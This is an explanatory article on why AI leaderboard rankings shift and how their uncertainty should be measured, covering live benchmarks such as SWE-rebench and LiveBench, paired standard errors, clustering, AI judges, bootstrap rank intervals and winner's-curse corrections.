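# Rank instability and uncertainty reporting on live AI leaderboards

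## Live leaderboards and why their order changes

A leaderboard for AI models is a public table that ranks models by their score on a set of test tasks. On the older kind, the tasks stay the same for years. The operator of a live leaderboard replaces or adds to the tasks over time, often every month or every few months, and scores models on the new ones. Rankings on a live leaderboard change a lot, and they can change even when the models stay the same.

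On SWE-rebench, the cloud company Nebius gives models real problem reports ("issues") from the code-sharing site GitHub and counts how many each model resolves. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) introduced a leaderboard with questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. On ForecastBench, models assign probabilities to future events and are scored as the outcomes come in.

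### Why operators renew the tasks

The main reason is contamination. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include published test tasks. A model trained on a task may recall the answer, and its score then overstates how well it would do on a new task of the same kind. White and colleagues cite earlier work on Codeforces, a programming contest site, in which models did far worse on problems that appeared after the models' training data ended.

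SWE-bench Verified is the best-known example of a benchmark being dropped. OpenAI published this fixed set of 500 GitHub problems in August 2024, and developers then used it to advertise their models' coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, and its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives flawed tests and training leakage as the reasons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, the company found that three leading models had memorised some of the original fixes: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The Decoder also pointed out that OpenAI may have a motive for retiring the test, since contamination can inflate its rivals' scores, though one of the three models is OpenAI's own.

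Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, ran the same pairing of model and agent software (the program that lets a model read files and run commands) on the original SWE-bench and on issues from 2024 onwards. Scores were consistently lower on the newer issues. That drop alone doesn't show whether the model had memorised the older issues or the newer ones were harder, since the newer issues came from 93 code repositories and the older ones from 12.

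With fresh tasks, dates can at least help show whether a model could have seen a task in training. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) compares each issue's creation date with each model's release date, and flags a leaderboard score if some of the issues behind it are older than the model.

Because a live leaderboard renews its tasks, it has editions. For each edition, the operator scores the models on a window, which is a set of tasks usually defined by date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that each LiveBench release fixes a task set and a judging rubric, which makes scores within one release comparable. Windows can be small. The January 2026 window of SWE-rebench had 48 tasks, according to the technology site AI-Radar (2026), and the February window had 57 (SWE-rebench, 2026). AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reported that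 for the spring the operators moved to a larger batch of 110 tasks from March, April and part of May. Visitors to the site can also set the start and end dates themselves, so SWE-rebench has a separate order for each choice of dates.

### A score is an estimate from a sample

People want to know from a model's score on 57 issues from February how well it handles issues of that sort in general. The 57 issues are a sample, and a different 57 would have given a different score and perhaps a different order. Task-sampling noise is the variation in a score that comes from which tasks the operator drew.

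Run noise is the variation in results when the same model attempts the same tasks again. Language models generate output partly at random, and in a long coding session one early choice can determine whether the fix works. The SWE-rebench operators therefore run every model five times and report the average with an error figure. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34 of the 57 tasks in all five runs and another six in some runs but not others. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 24 tasks in all five runs and another 18 in only some.

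The usual measure of noise is the standard error: the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would have with unlimited data. For a model that either solves a task or fails it, the formula is

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks. A model that solves 60% of 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069, or about 7 points. Roughly two times in three, the score lands within one standard error of the long-run value, and about nineteen times in twenty within two, so a score of 60% on 50 tasks is compatible with anything from about 46% to 74%. Because n sits under a square root, an operator needs four times as many tasks to halve the error.

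The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula, by redrawing the observed tasks with replacement many times and recomputing the result each time. For the model above, with 30 successes and 20 failures, a computer picks one of the 50 outcomes at random, puts it back, and repeats this until it has 50 draws. Their average is one bootstrap score, perhaps 56% or 64%. The computer produces thousands of these scores, and their spread is about 7 points, as before. The method also works for results such as a model's position in a table, for which there is no simple formula. White and colleagues use the bootstrap for the error bars on their LiveBench scores.

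The right quantity for comparing two models is the paired difference, which is the gap between them computed task by task on the same tasks. Suppose model X solves 30 of 50 tasks and model Y solves 27. If both solved the same 25, then X alone solved five, Y alone solved two, and both failed the other 18. Only the seven tasks where they differ give evidence about which model is better. The other 43 cancel out, which removes the luck that affects both models when a window has many easy or hard tasks. The gap between two models is therefore usually less noisy than a reader would guess from their separate errors.

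A leaderboard score can be very noisy compared with the gaps between entries. In the February window of SWE-rebench, the ten entries from 13th to 22nd place scored between 56.8% and 58.9%. Each of the 57 tasks was worth 1.75 points, so reliably solving one more would have moved the 22nd entry up to 16th.

### What moves a model up or down

Seven things can change a model's position, and several of them often happen in the same update.

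1. New tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues scored the same models with the same agent software on issues from January 2025 and again on issues from March and April. DeepSeek-V3-0324 led its predecessor DeepSeek-V3-1226 by 21.7% to 19.1% in the first window and trailed it by 21.3% to 21.9% in the second. The published percentages fit windows of 117 and 105 tasks, on which a score near 21% has a standard error of up to 4 points, so chance could easily produce this swap. Contamination is another candidate. The newer model came out in March, after the January issues were already public.

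2. New runs of the same model. An operator who repeats the test on an unchanged window gets slightly different scores, and where entries stand a few tenths of a point apart, that is enough to reorder them.

3. Newly resolved outcomes. On a forecasting leaderboard a model may have submitted its probabilities months ago. Its score still moves whenever one of the events happens or fails to happen.

4. A changed mix of task types. LiveBench's overall score in 2024 was the plain average of six subject scores. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood second and third, the October version at 58.5 and the June version at 58.2. The October version owed its lead to coding, where it was ahead by 67.1 to 60.8. Leave coding out and average the other five subjects, and the June version leads by 57.7 to 56.8, with not one answer changed. Operators do revise the mix this heavily. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence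 Benchmarking*, the method page of a firm that ranks models on a combined index, has nine tests in the current index and fourteen on its retired list. The firm's October 2026 revision put 60% of the weight on private test sets or hidden answers and gave more to agent tasks. The lead of the top model over the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download it) went from 3 points to 12, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reported, adding that the open models had not become worse overnight.

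5. Changed test rules. For the February 2026 window the SWE-rebench operators removed the worked demonstration from the prompt, dropped the limit of 80 steps per task, and began to supply the names of functions that the hidden tests call. Such changes help some models more than others. The operators had noticed earlier that GLM-4.6 ran into the 80-step limit about twice as often as GLM-4.5. When they doubled the limit for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, its score rose from 36.3% to 38.3%. Rules can even differ within one table. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a set of coding leaderboards, raised its limit from 250 steps to 500 in July 2026 for newer models.

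6. Models added or withdrawn. On 20 March 2026 SWE-rebench gained seven models and retired ten. In the November 2026 update of LiveBench, by then in a second version built mostly on agent tasks, seven new models entered, one of them in seventh place, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*. An entry at seventh pushes everything below it down by one. On a table of average scores it can't reverse the order of two models that were already there.

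7. A different model under the same name. SWE-rebench also lists finished coding products for reference. The row called Junie ran mainly on Google's Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the final February results. The row called Codex went from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.4. Developers can do the same to a plain model by pointing an existing name at a new version, which is why careful operators put a date in the name, as in "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14".

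### What a swap between fixed versions can mean

Only the last of these causes involves a change in the model being tested. A fixed model version's weights don't change after release, so its capability stays the same from one window to the next. If two fixed versions swap places, the cause is a change in the sample (of tasks, runs or outcomes), the task mix or the rules.

Two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot changed order on SWE-rebench between January and February 2026. In the January window, Kimi K2 Thinking led Kimi K2.5 by 43.8% to 37.9%, and the operators wrote that it "substantially outperforms" K2.5. In February, K2.5 led by 58.5% to 57.4%. K2.5 gained more than 20 points in a month, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained nearly 14. The February update introduced new tasks and changed the rules, so readers can't tell from the published scores how much of the reversal came from each.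 To find out, the operators would have to rerun the January tasks under the February rules.

The swap may still carry information. A fixed model can be better than its rival at one kind of task and worse at another, and a window with more of the second kind will lower its score relative to the rival's. Its knowledge also becomes outdated. A model trained in 2024 has not seen a software library that came out in 2026, so its score on new tasks may drift down. Both effects reflect how well the model fits the tasks, which matters to someone choosing a model for current work, but neither is evidence that the model has become worse.

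### Whether a model is better, and whether the order will hold

Leaderboard readers often confuse whether one model is better than another with whether the order will hold in the next window, though the two questions can have different answers.

Suppose model X would solve 60% of all tasks of some kind and model Y would solve 55%. In a random window of 50 tasks, if the two models' successes are independent, Y finishes ahead about 27% of the time and the two tie another 7%, so X fails to lead in about a third of windows. Real models tend to succeed on the same tasks, which makes these outcomes less frequent but doesn't eliminate them.

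More data helps far more in judging whether X is better than Y than in predicting which will win the next window. Over 2,000 tasks from past windows, the standard error of the 5-point gap between them would be about 1.6 points, and a reader could be fairly confident that X is better. Y would still have the same chance of winning the next window, because that window would still have 50 tasks.

The results don't show which of the two DeepSeek versions is better. Pooled over both windows, the newer one leads by roughly 21.5% to 20.4%, a gap far too small to rank them on about 220 tasks. Even if the newer version had led in both windows, that wouldn't have settled much, because two equally good models keep the same order from one window to the next about half the time.

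## Measuring the noise in a score and in a gap

Any operator who keeps results for each task can compute the standard error of a gap, such as the one between the two DeepSeek versions, in a few lines of code. But it is easy to put the wrong numbers into the calculation, as some well-known leaderboards do.

### From raw results to a standard error

The operator starts from a table with one row per attempt, holding the task, the model, the run and the result (1 for solved, 0 for failed). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the calculation that much later work builds on:

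1. Average each model's runs within each task. A model that solves a task in three runs out of five scores 0.6 on it.
2. Average the task scores to get the model's leaderboard score.
3. Compute the standard error from the spread of the task scores.
4. For each pair of models, subtract one model's score from the other's on every task, and compute the standard error of those differences in the same way.

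The formula for step 3 is

standard error = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

where sᵢ is the score on task i, s̄ is the average and n is the number of tasks. With one run per task it gives almost exactly the √(p(1 − p)/n) of the previous section.

For step 4 there is a shortcut when each model has one run. The difference on a task is then +1 if only the first model solves it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they agree. Call the share of tasks on which they disagree d, and the gap between their scores Δ. The squared differences average d, the differences themselves average Δ, and a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. So

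standard error of the gap = √( (d − Δ²) / n )

Models X and Y from the previous section disagreed on seven of 50 tasks (d = 0.14), and their scores differed by 6 points (Δ = 0.06). The standard error of that gap is 5.2 points. Someone who knew only the two scores would have to combine their standard errors as √(SE_X² + SE_Y²), which gives 9.9 points.

Wang (2025) shows in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this formula, the bootstrap and the sign test agree when there is enough data. The sign test uses only the tasks where the models disagree and calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. Seven tosses split 5–2 or more unevenly 45% of the time, so X's lead over Y is weak evidence that X is better.

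With so few disagreements, the coin-toss count is safer than the formula, which relies on a bell-curve approximation. *Position* (2025) argues against that approximation for any test with fewer than a few hundred questions, which covers most SWE-rebench windows. The approximation's accuracy depends on the score. For a model that solves 37 of 57 tasks, it gives a 95% range of 52% to 77%, close to the 52% to 76% from the Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples. For a model that solves all 57, it gives an error of zero, which cannot be right with so few tasks.

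### A five-model example

Suppose a leaderboard scores five models on 200 tasks, with one run per model. Model A solves 64%, B 62%, C 61%, D 55% and E 52%. Each pair of models disagrees on 36 tasks (18%).

For A and B, the standard error of the gap is √((0.18 − 0.02²)/200), or 3.0 points. For A and E, which have the largest gap, it is 2.9 points. If the operator ignores the pairing and combines the two models' separate standard errors, which are about 3.4 to 3.5 points each, every gap gets a standard error of about 4.9 points. The unpaired formula assumes that the models' successes are unrelated. If they were, A and B would disagree on 47% of the tasks instead of the 18% observed.

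| Pair | Tasks only the first solves | Tasks only the second solves | Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors, paired | Gap in standard errors, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 20 | 16 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| A–C | 21 | 15 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A–D | 27 | 9 | 9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| A–E | 30 | 6 | 12 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| B–C | 19 | 17 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B–D | 25 | 11 | 7 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| B–E | 28 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
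| C–D | 24 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| C–E | 27 | 9 | 9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| D–E | 21 | 15 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With pairing, all six gaps between the top three models and the bottom two are at least two standard errors, before correcting for testing ten pairs at once. Without pairing, only two of the six are that large, based on the same results. Neither method separates A, B and C from one another.

An 18% disagreement is plausible but a little optimistic for single runs. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a gap with one run each is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. In the example, that would be 3.4 points.

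Pairing can also help less. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six small open models on the same 1,497 exam questions, of which they got only 24% to 29% right. Pairing cut the standard error of a gap from about 1.6 points to 1.3, and five of the 15 gaps were statistically significant with or without it. Mandujano Reyes also fitted one statistical model to all six at once. The first version included a term for each question's subject but none for the question itself, so it lost most of the benefit of pairing.

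### What SWE-rebench's error column measures

SWE-rebench reports error in a column headed "Resolved Rate SEM" (standard error of the mean). In the February 2026 table, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first with 65.3% and an SEM of 0.66 points. A reader could easily conclude that its true score lies between 64% and 66.6%, clearly above nearly every other model's.

The SEM measures only run noise, not task-sampling noise, because all five runs used the same 57 tasks. It is the standard deviation of the five runs' scores divided by the square root of five. Five runs on 57 tasks make 285 attempts, and a score of 65.3% means 186 of them succeeded. With that total, an SEM of 0.66 fits only one set of results, in which the runs solved 36, 37, 37, 38 and 38 tasks.

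The standard error can be calculated from the task counts that SWE-rebench publishes. For Opus 4.6, 34 tasks have a score of 1, 17 have a score of 0, and the remaining six have 16 successes between them. The formula in step 3 gives a standard error between 6.0 and 6.1 points, which is nine times the published figure. The exact value depends on how the 16 successes are divided among the six tasks.

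The column can also mislead readers about which scores are more precise. DeepSeek-V3.2 has an SEM of 1.45, more than double that of Opus 4.6, because it solved many tasks in only some of its runs. But its standard error over tasks is roughly 5.5 points, about the same as Opus 4.6's or slightly smaller.

The first ten entries in the table run from 65.3% to 60.0%, a gap of 5.3 points, which is less than one standard error of the leader's own score. That comparison ignores pairing, but a paired comparison doesn't establish the order either. The gap amounts to three tasks. The lead would be clearest if, in a single run, the first entry solved everything the tenth solved and three tasks more. Even then, if the two were equally good, all three disagreements would favor the same entry a quarter of the time. If they disagreed on 18% of the tasks, like the models in the example, the gap would have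 a standard error of 5.6 points. Averaging five runs would reduce that error somewhat, but probably not by enough to establish the lead.

Pairing also requires that both models attempted the same tasks, which the printed table doesn't guarantee. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in tenth place, solved 69.6% of its tasks at least once. That percentage matches 39 tasks out of 56 but no whole number of tasks out of 57, so one task was probably missing from its results.

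An error figure based on runs alone is right for judging whether the order would hold if the operator ran the same 57 tasks again. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test, where the examiners publish the questions and only those questions matter. But almost nobody reads a coding leaderboard as a measure of performance on its own tasks alone. Wang makes the same objection to Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work with fewer than 100 tasks, whose confidence intervals also leave out task-sampling noise.

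The SEM is a rough measure even of run noise because it is based on just five totals. Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each and found that an estimate from the run totals had about 500 times the variance of one from the results on each question. For Opus 4.6, the task counts imply run noise of 0.9 to 1.05 points, compared with the SEM of 0.66. In January the SWE-rebench operators took the model's low SEM as a sign of stable performance, but the 34 tasks it solved in all five runs are better evidence of stability.

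### Why repeated runs still matter

Run noise is not negligible. It is small compared with task-sampling noise in a single score, but pairing removes much of the task-sampling noise from a gap and leaves all of the run noise.

Models' results vary considerably from run to run, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model always choose the most likely next word. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, had the same model attempt 980 tasks twice at that setting, and 113 of the results (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. For a second model, 12.7% flipped. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

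The self-disagreement rate shows how much extra runs can reduce the standard error of the gap. In the five-model example, A and B disagree on 18% of tasks. If each would disagree with itself on 11.5% of tasks, then run noise accounts for 0.115 of the 0.18 under the square root, and real differences between the models on particular tasks account for the other 0.065. Five runs per model would cut the standard error from 3.0 points to 2.1. Unlimited runs would cut it only to 1.8, because the leaderboard would still have the same 200 tasks.

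Wang found the same pattern in real data, with run noise making up more than half of the noise in a paired gap in most of the tests examined. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models needed to be 11 points apart to pass the usual significance test without pairing or repeated runs. They needed to be 8 points apart with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points apart with both pairing and repeated runs.

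Extra runs may barely reduce the noise in a single score. Opus 4.6 either succeeded in every run or failed in every run on most of the 57 tasks, so its five runs lowered its standard error only from 6.3 points to about 6.0.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for more runs. Miller points out that it changes the model being tested and can increase the variance between questions. For example, if a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to zero turns each chance into either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

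### Runs are not extra tasks

Five attempts at one issue mostly show how the model does on that issue and give little information about the next one, so pooling all the attempts and treating each as a separate task understates the standard error. For Opus 4.6, this would mean 285 tasks and a standard error of 2.8 points, less than half the correct figure.

Counting repeated runs as separate tasks understates the standard error more as the number of runs per task rises. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tests eight combinations of model and agent software on private company code. It has 640 scored attempts, 80 per combination, but only ten tasks. The leader, Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8% of its attempts. Treating those 80 attempts as 80 tasks gives a standard error of 5.4 points. If the model tends to solve a task either always or never, the real standard error is about 15 points.

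### Tasks that share a source

The same problem arises between tasks. Several issues from one code repository, or several questions about one text, are not independent draws, because a model that knows the source well gains on all of them together. Statisticians call such groups clusters. The remedy is to add up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of (sum of the deviations in the cluster)² )

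For a single score, the deviation is the task score minus the model's average. For a gap, it is the difference between the two models' scores on the task minus their average difference. If every cluster holds one task, the result is the ordinary standard error.

Clustering can increase the standard error a lot or hardly at all. In Miller's measurements with Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the ratio averaged between 1.4 and 2.1, rising with the size of the clusters and the similarity of the questions in them.

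Clustering by repository is a small problem for the February window of SWE-rebench, which has 57 tasks from 46 repositories. If eleven repositories supplied two tasks each, even identical results within every pair would raise the standard error by only 18%. Clustering is a much larger problem for the original SWE-bench. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that 850 of its 2,294 tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. The original SWE-bench also has only 12 repositories, too few for the clustered formula to be reliable.

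In the five-model example, suppose the 200 tasks came from 50 repositories with four tasks each, and the differences between two models had a correlation of 0.2 within a repository. The variance of the gap would grow by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and its standard error would rise from 3.0 points to 3.8. C's lead over D would then be 1.6 standard errors instead of 2.

Whole categories can act as clusters too. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four models on question answering in several languages. Redrawing the questions within a language typically moved a model's score by about 1 point, and repeating the answers moved it by somewhat less, but scores in different languages varied by 5 to 12 points. Whether an operator should include variation between categories in the uncertainty depends on what the ranking is meant to measure. A leaderboard that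 ranks models on six named subjects can treat the subjects as fixed, but if the ranking is meant to reflect general ability, the choice of subjects is another source of chance.

### When an AI model is the judge

Many tasks have no pass-or-fail check like the tests used for code, so operators often have another AI model grade the answers. This adds two kinds of noise. The judge may give the same answer different grades on different occasions, which averages out like run noise. It may also consistently favor certain answers, such as long ones, which shifts some models' scores on every task.

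More tasks can't reduce the second kind. Suppose that the choice of judge typically moves the gap between A and B by 2 points. With 200 tasks, the full standard error is √(3.0² + 2²), or 3.6 points, so the usual figure of 3.0 slightly understates the uncertainty. With 20,000 tasks, the usual calculation gives 0.3 points, but the real uncertainty is still about 2. This is why ordinary confidence intervals miss the true value more often as the data grow, a result reported in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). Messing also reports that a different judge or a reworded prompt can be enough to reverse a ranking.

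To measure this noise, an operator has to grade the same answers with several judges and see how much the score gaps change. In July 2026, Senior SWE-Bench, a coding leaderboard that scores solutions on taste as well as correctness, switched to a panel of judge models to reduce the variance (Ehrenberg, 2026). It also began to run each model three times. Three models then tied for first place at 34.7%. A panel averages out preferences specific to one judge, but not those that all its judges share.

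### Bootstrapping with repeated runs

With several runs per task there is more than one way to do the bootstrap, and some of the natural-looking ways are wrong. Engineers at the job site Indeed tested five schemes on a simulated model with a known accuracy of 70%. They built 95% intervals in 2,000 trials and counted how often the interval contained the true value, which should be 95% of the time. With 200 tasks, and five runs per task in all schemes but the first, they got these results:

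| Scheme | Intervals containing the true value | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One run per task; redraw the tasks | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Redraw the tasks and keep all five runs of each | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Redraw the tasks, then redraw the runs within each | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Redraw the tasks and keep one random run of each | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Take the most common answer to each task, then redraw the tasks | 0.0% | 8.9 |

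The second scheme is the best choice. Redrawing the runs as well counts the run noise twice, and keeping one random run gives the uncertainty of a single run, although the score is an average of five. The last scheme measures the accuracy of the majority answer instead of the average accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time on a two-way question, the majority of three answers is right 78% of the time.

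Nearly all the noise in this simulation came from the runs, which exaggerates the differences between the schemes. For a model like Opus 4.6 on SWE-rebench, where nearly all the noise comes from the tasks, the second, third and fourth schemes would give widths within about 5% of one another. Taking the most common answer would still estimate the wrong quantity.

For a gap between two models, the operator must also redraw the same tasks for both. In *Benchmaxxing Series*, the blogger cstorm125 (2026) simulated 2,000 benchmarks of 4,000 questions, with eight runs per model. Each benchmark compared a base model with an exact copy and with a model that was truly 1 point better. The paired calculation from step 4 detected the better model 99.5% of the time and wrongly flagged the copy as different 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When the bootstrap drew different questions for each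 model, it detected the better one only 0.3% of the time. The worst method redrew only the runs, 30 times, and then divided the error by √30 as if those redraws were fresh data. It wrongly flagged the copy in 40% of the benchmarks.

In that simulation, error bars based on 30 genuine runs, with no allowance for task-sampling noise, also did well, flagging the copy only 6.1% of the time. But an exact copy has the same strengths and weaknesses as the original, so the choice of tasks can't favour either. Two different models with equal overall ability will each be better at some tasks, so the choice of tasks can favour one of them. On a real leaderboard, error bars based on runs alone would miss this effect, however many runs the operator did.

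## Rank intervals from resampling the tasks

The standard error of a gap covers only one pair of models, but a model's rank depends on its gaps to all the others. The operator can use the bootstrap to find the range of ranks that are plausible given the data. The bootstrap resamples the tasks thousands of times, ranks the models again each time and records each model's rank.

### From redraws to an interval

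The operator starts from a table with one row per task and one column per model. Each cell holds the model's average score across its runs on that task.

1. Draw rows at random, with replacement, until the redraw has as many rows as the original table. Some tasks will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average each model's scores over the drawn rows, and rank the models.
3. Record every model's position. If two models tie for third place, credit each with half a finish in third and half in fourth.
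4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 several thousand times.
5. For each model, work out the share of redraws in which it took each position.

These shares form the rank probability matrix, which has a row for each model and a column for each position. Every row and column adds up to 100%.

The rank interval comes from a single row. Suppose a model finishes first in 8% of redraws, second in 30%, third in 35%, fourth in 20% and fifth in 7%. An 80% interval leaves out at most 10% of the finishes at each end. The running total from first place down passes 10% at second place and 90% at fourth, so the interval is 2 to 4. A 95% interval uses thresholds of 2.5% and 97.5%, which widens it to 1 to 5.

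### One redraw for all the models

Step 1 draws whole rows, so all the models are scored on the same tasks in each redraw. Redrawing the tasks separately for each model would lose the benefit of pairing, just as it would for the gap between two models.

Suppose model X solves 120 of 200 tasks and model Y solves 108. X solves 14 tasks that Y misses, and Y solves two that X misses. If both models are scored on the same redrawn tasks, Y finishes ahead less than once in 1,000 redraws. If the tasks are redrawn separately for each model, Y finishes ahead about once in ten. In a table of 50 models, the extra noise from separate redraws would widen nearly every interval.

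Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, found that shared redraws could mislead when statisticians rank thousands of genes using data from perhaps 20 to 200 people. They recommended redrawing each gene's data separately, even if the genes are not strictly independent. Their argument concerns long lists of weakly related items, and it is strongest for calculations that hold one item's data fixed. The case for shared redraws is much stronger for AI leaderboards, because they have far fewer entries and the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

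### When models are nearly tied

The ordinary bootstrap overstates the certainty of the order between nearly tied models. If two models are equally good, each has a 50% chance of finishing ahead on a new window. But one will have scored higher by chance on the observed window, and the bootstrap treats that gap as the true one. If the lead is one standard error of the gap, which is common, the leading model finishes ahead in 84% of redraws. With a lead of two standard errors, this rises to 98%.

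The share of redraws that a model wins is roughly Φ(z), where z is its observed lead in standard errors and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. For two equally good models, z follows a bell curve, which makes every value of Φ(z) from 0 to 1 equally likely. So in one window out of five, one of the two models wins more than 90% of redraws. A larger window doesn't make this less frequent, because the standard error and the chance gap between the models shrink together.

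Hall and Miller proved that the problem is general. As the data grow, the ordinary bootstrap gets the distribution of a rank right only for an item that has no ties or near ties. Otherwise it still finds the right set of possible positions but gives them the wrong probabilities. They illustrate this with five equal items, one of which scores one standard error above its true value while the other four score exactly their true values. Across redraws, that item's average position is 1.95 instead of 3, so the bootstrap ranks it too high. The variance of its position is 1.4 instead of 2, so the bootstrap also makes its position look too certain.

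Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, built ordinary bootstrap intervals for 10 or 30 simulated models at confidence levels from 90% to 98%. On average, the intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time when there were no ties, but only 66% of the time when there were. For 30 models with ties at the 95% level, the figure was about 57%, whether there were 10 measurements per model or 200. This test is strict. If five models tie for first, each has a true rank of 1 to 5, and an interval counts as correct only if it covers all five positions.

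Other statisticians have reached the same conclusion. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) describes simple bootstrap intervals for journal ranks as too narrow when journals are close. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against using the bootstrap for ranks at all, because the differences between institutions tend to be small. Differences between models at the top of most AI leaderboards also tend to be small.

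### Drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark holds

One remedy is the m-out-of-N bootstrap, in which each redraw contains m tasks from a benchmark of N, with m smaller than N. Smaller redraws are noisier, so a small accidental gap in the original data has less influence on which model wins. The share of redraws won by the observed leader falls from Φ(z) to Φ(z√(m/N)).

This table shows the effect on a benchmark of 500 tasks:

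| Observed lead (standard errors) | Share won, drawing 500 tasks | Drawing 268 | Drawing 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 77% | 58% |
| 2 | 98% | 93% | 66% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 74% |

With 22 tasks per redraw, a lead of one standard error looks weak, which is right if the models are tied. But a lead of three standard errors also looks weak, even though a lead that large rarely happens by chance. With 268 tasks per redraw, the larger lead stays clear, but much of the overconfidence about near ties remains.

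No choice of m works for every gap. Hall and Miller proved that the method gives the right rank distribution if every gap is either much smaller than the noise in the full data or much larger than the noise in a redraw. It can fail for gaps in between, and leaderboards have many of them.

The change can still be large in practice. Hall and Miller ranked 75 secondary schools in New South Wales by the share of final-year exams in which pupils earned a credit. The ordinary bootstrap gave 95% intervals that averaged more than 14 places wide. Drawing only 35.5% of each school's results made the intervals 58% wider, and the widest interval then covered 81% of the possible positions.

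Another way to avoid the problem is to bootstrap the differences between scores and derive the ranks from them. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) uses this approach, which remains valid in large samples with any number of ties or near ties.

### The winner's curse

Noise distorts the scores at the top of a table as well as the order. Any one model's score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the model in first place was probably lucky, because a lucky score is more likely to rank first. This tendency of the top score to overstate a model's true performance is called the winner's curse. The idea goes back to auctions of oil leases, where the winning bidder was often the one who had most overestimated the amount of oil.

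The size of the effect depends on how many models are closely matched. Among ten equally good models whose successes are unrelated, the top score is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high. On 50 tasks, with a standard error of 7 points, that would be nearly 11 points. Real models often succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the overstatement is usually a lot smaller.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use the m-out-of-N bootstrap both to correct the scores and to compute rank intervals. They call the combined output RULER, for Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report. In each redraw they compare a model's score on the drawn tasks with its score on the whole benchmark:

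correction for position k = √(m/N) × the average, over all redraws, of (redraw score of the model in position k − the same model's score on all N tasks)

This method treats each redraw as the leaderboard and the full benchmark as the truth. The gap between the winner's score on a redraw and its score on the full benchmark, averaged over redraws, estimates how much luck raised the winning score. Scores on m tasks are noisier than scores on N, so the average gap is scaled down by √(m/N). On SWE-bench Verified, the winner of a redraw of 268 tasks scored on average about 1.5 points higher on it than on all 500. Multiplying by √(268/500), or 0.73, gives a correction of 1.12 points for first place.

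The correction applies to a position in the ranking, not to a particular model. Lower positions have corrections too, and scores near the bottom of a group of equal models tend to be too low. When several models have the same observed score, Xu and colleagues give each the average correction for the positions they share.

The rank interval comes from the same redraws:

rank interval = from Q(α/2) to Q(1 − α/2)

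where Q(u) is the first position at which the running total of the model's row in the rank probability matrix reaches u. The default is α = 0.20, which gives the 80% interval described earlier. RULER also sorts the models into tiers. It goes down the table and keeps adding models to a tier for as long as all the intervals in it have at least one position in common.

### What RULER assumes

Xu and colleagues treat the tasks as independent draws from one population and the list of models as fixed. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, but different models' scores on the same task can be correlated in any way.

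Their proofs need the stronger assumption that the models fall into tiers, with exactly equal true scores inside each tier and clear gaps between tiers. Under this assumption, the overstatement of the top score shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the error left after the correction shrinks faster. With enough tasks, the method also recovers the true tiers. Xu and colleagues call the assumption a deliberate idealisation, since few models have exactly the same ability.

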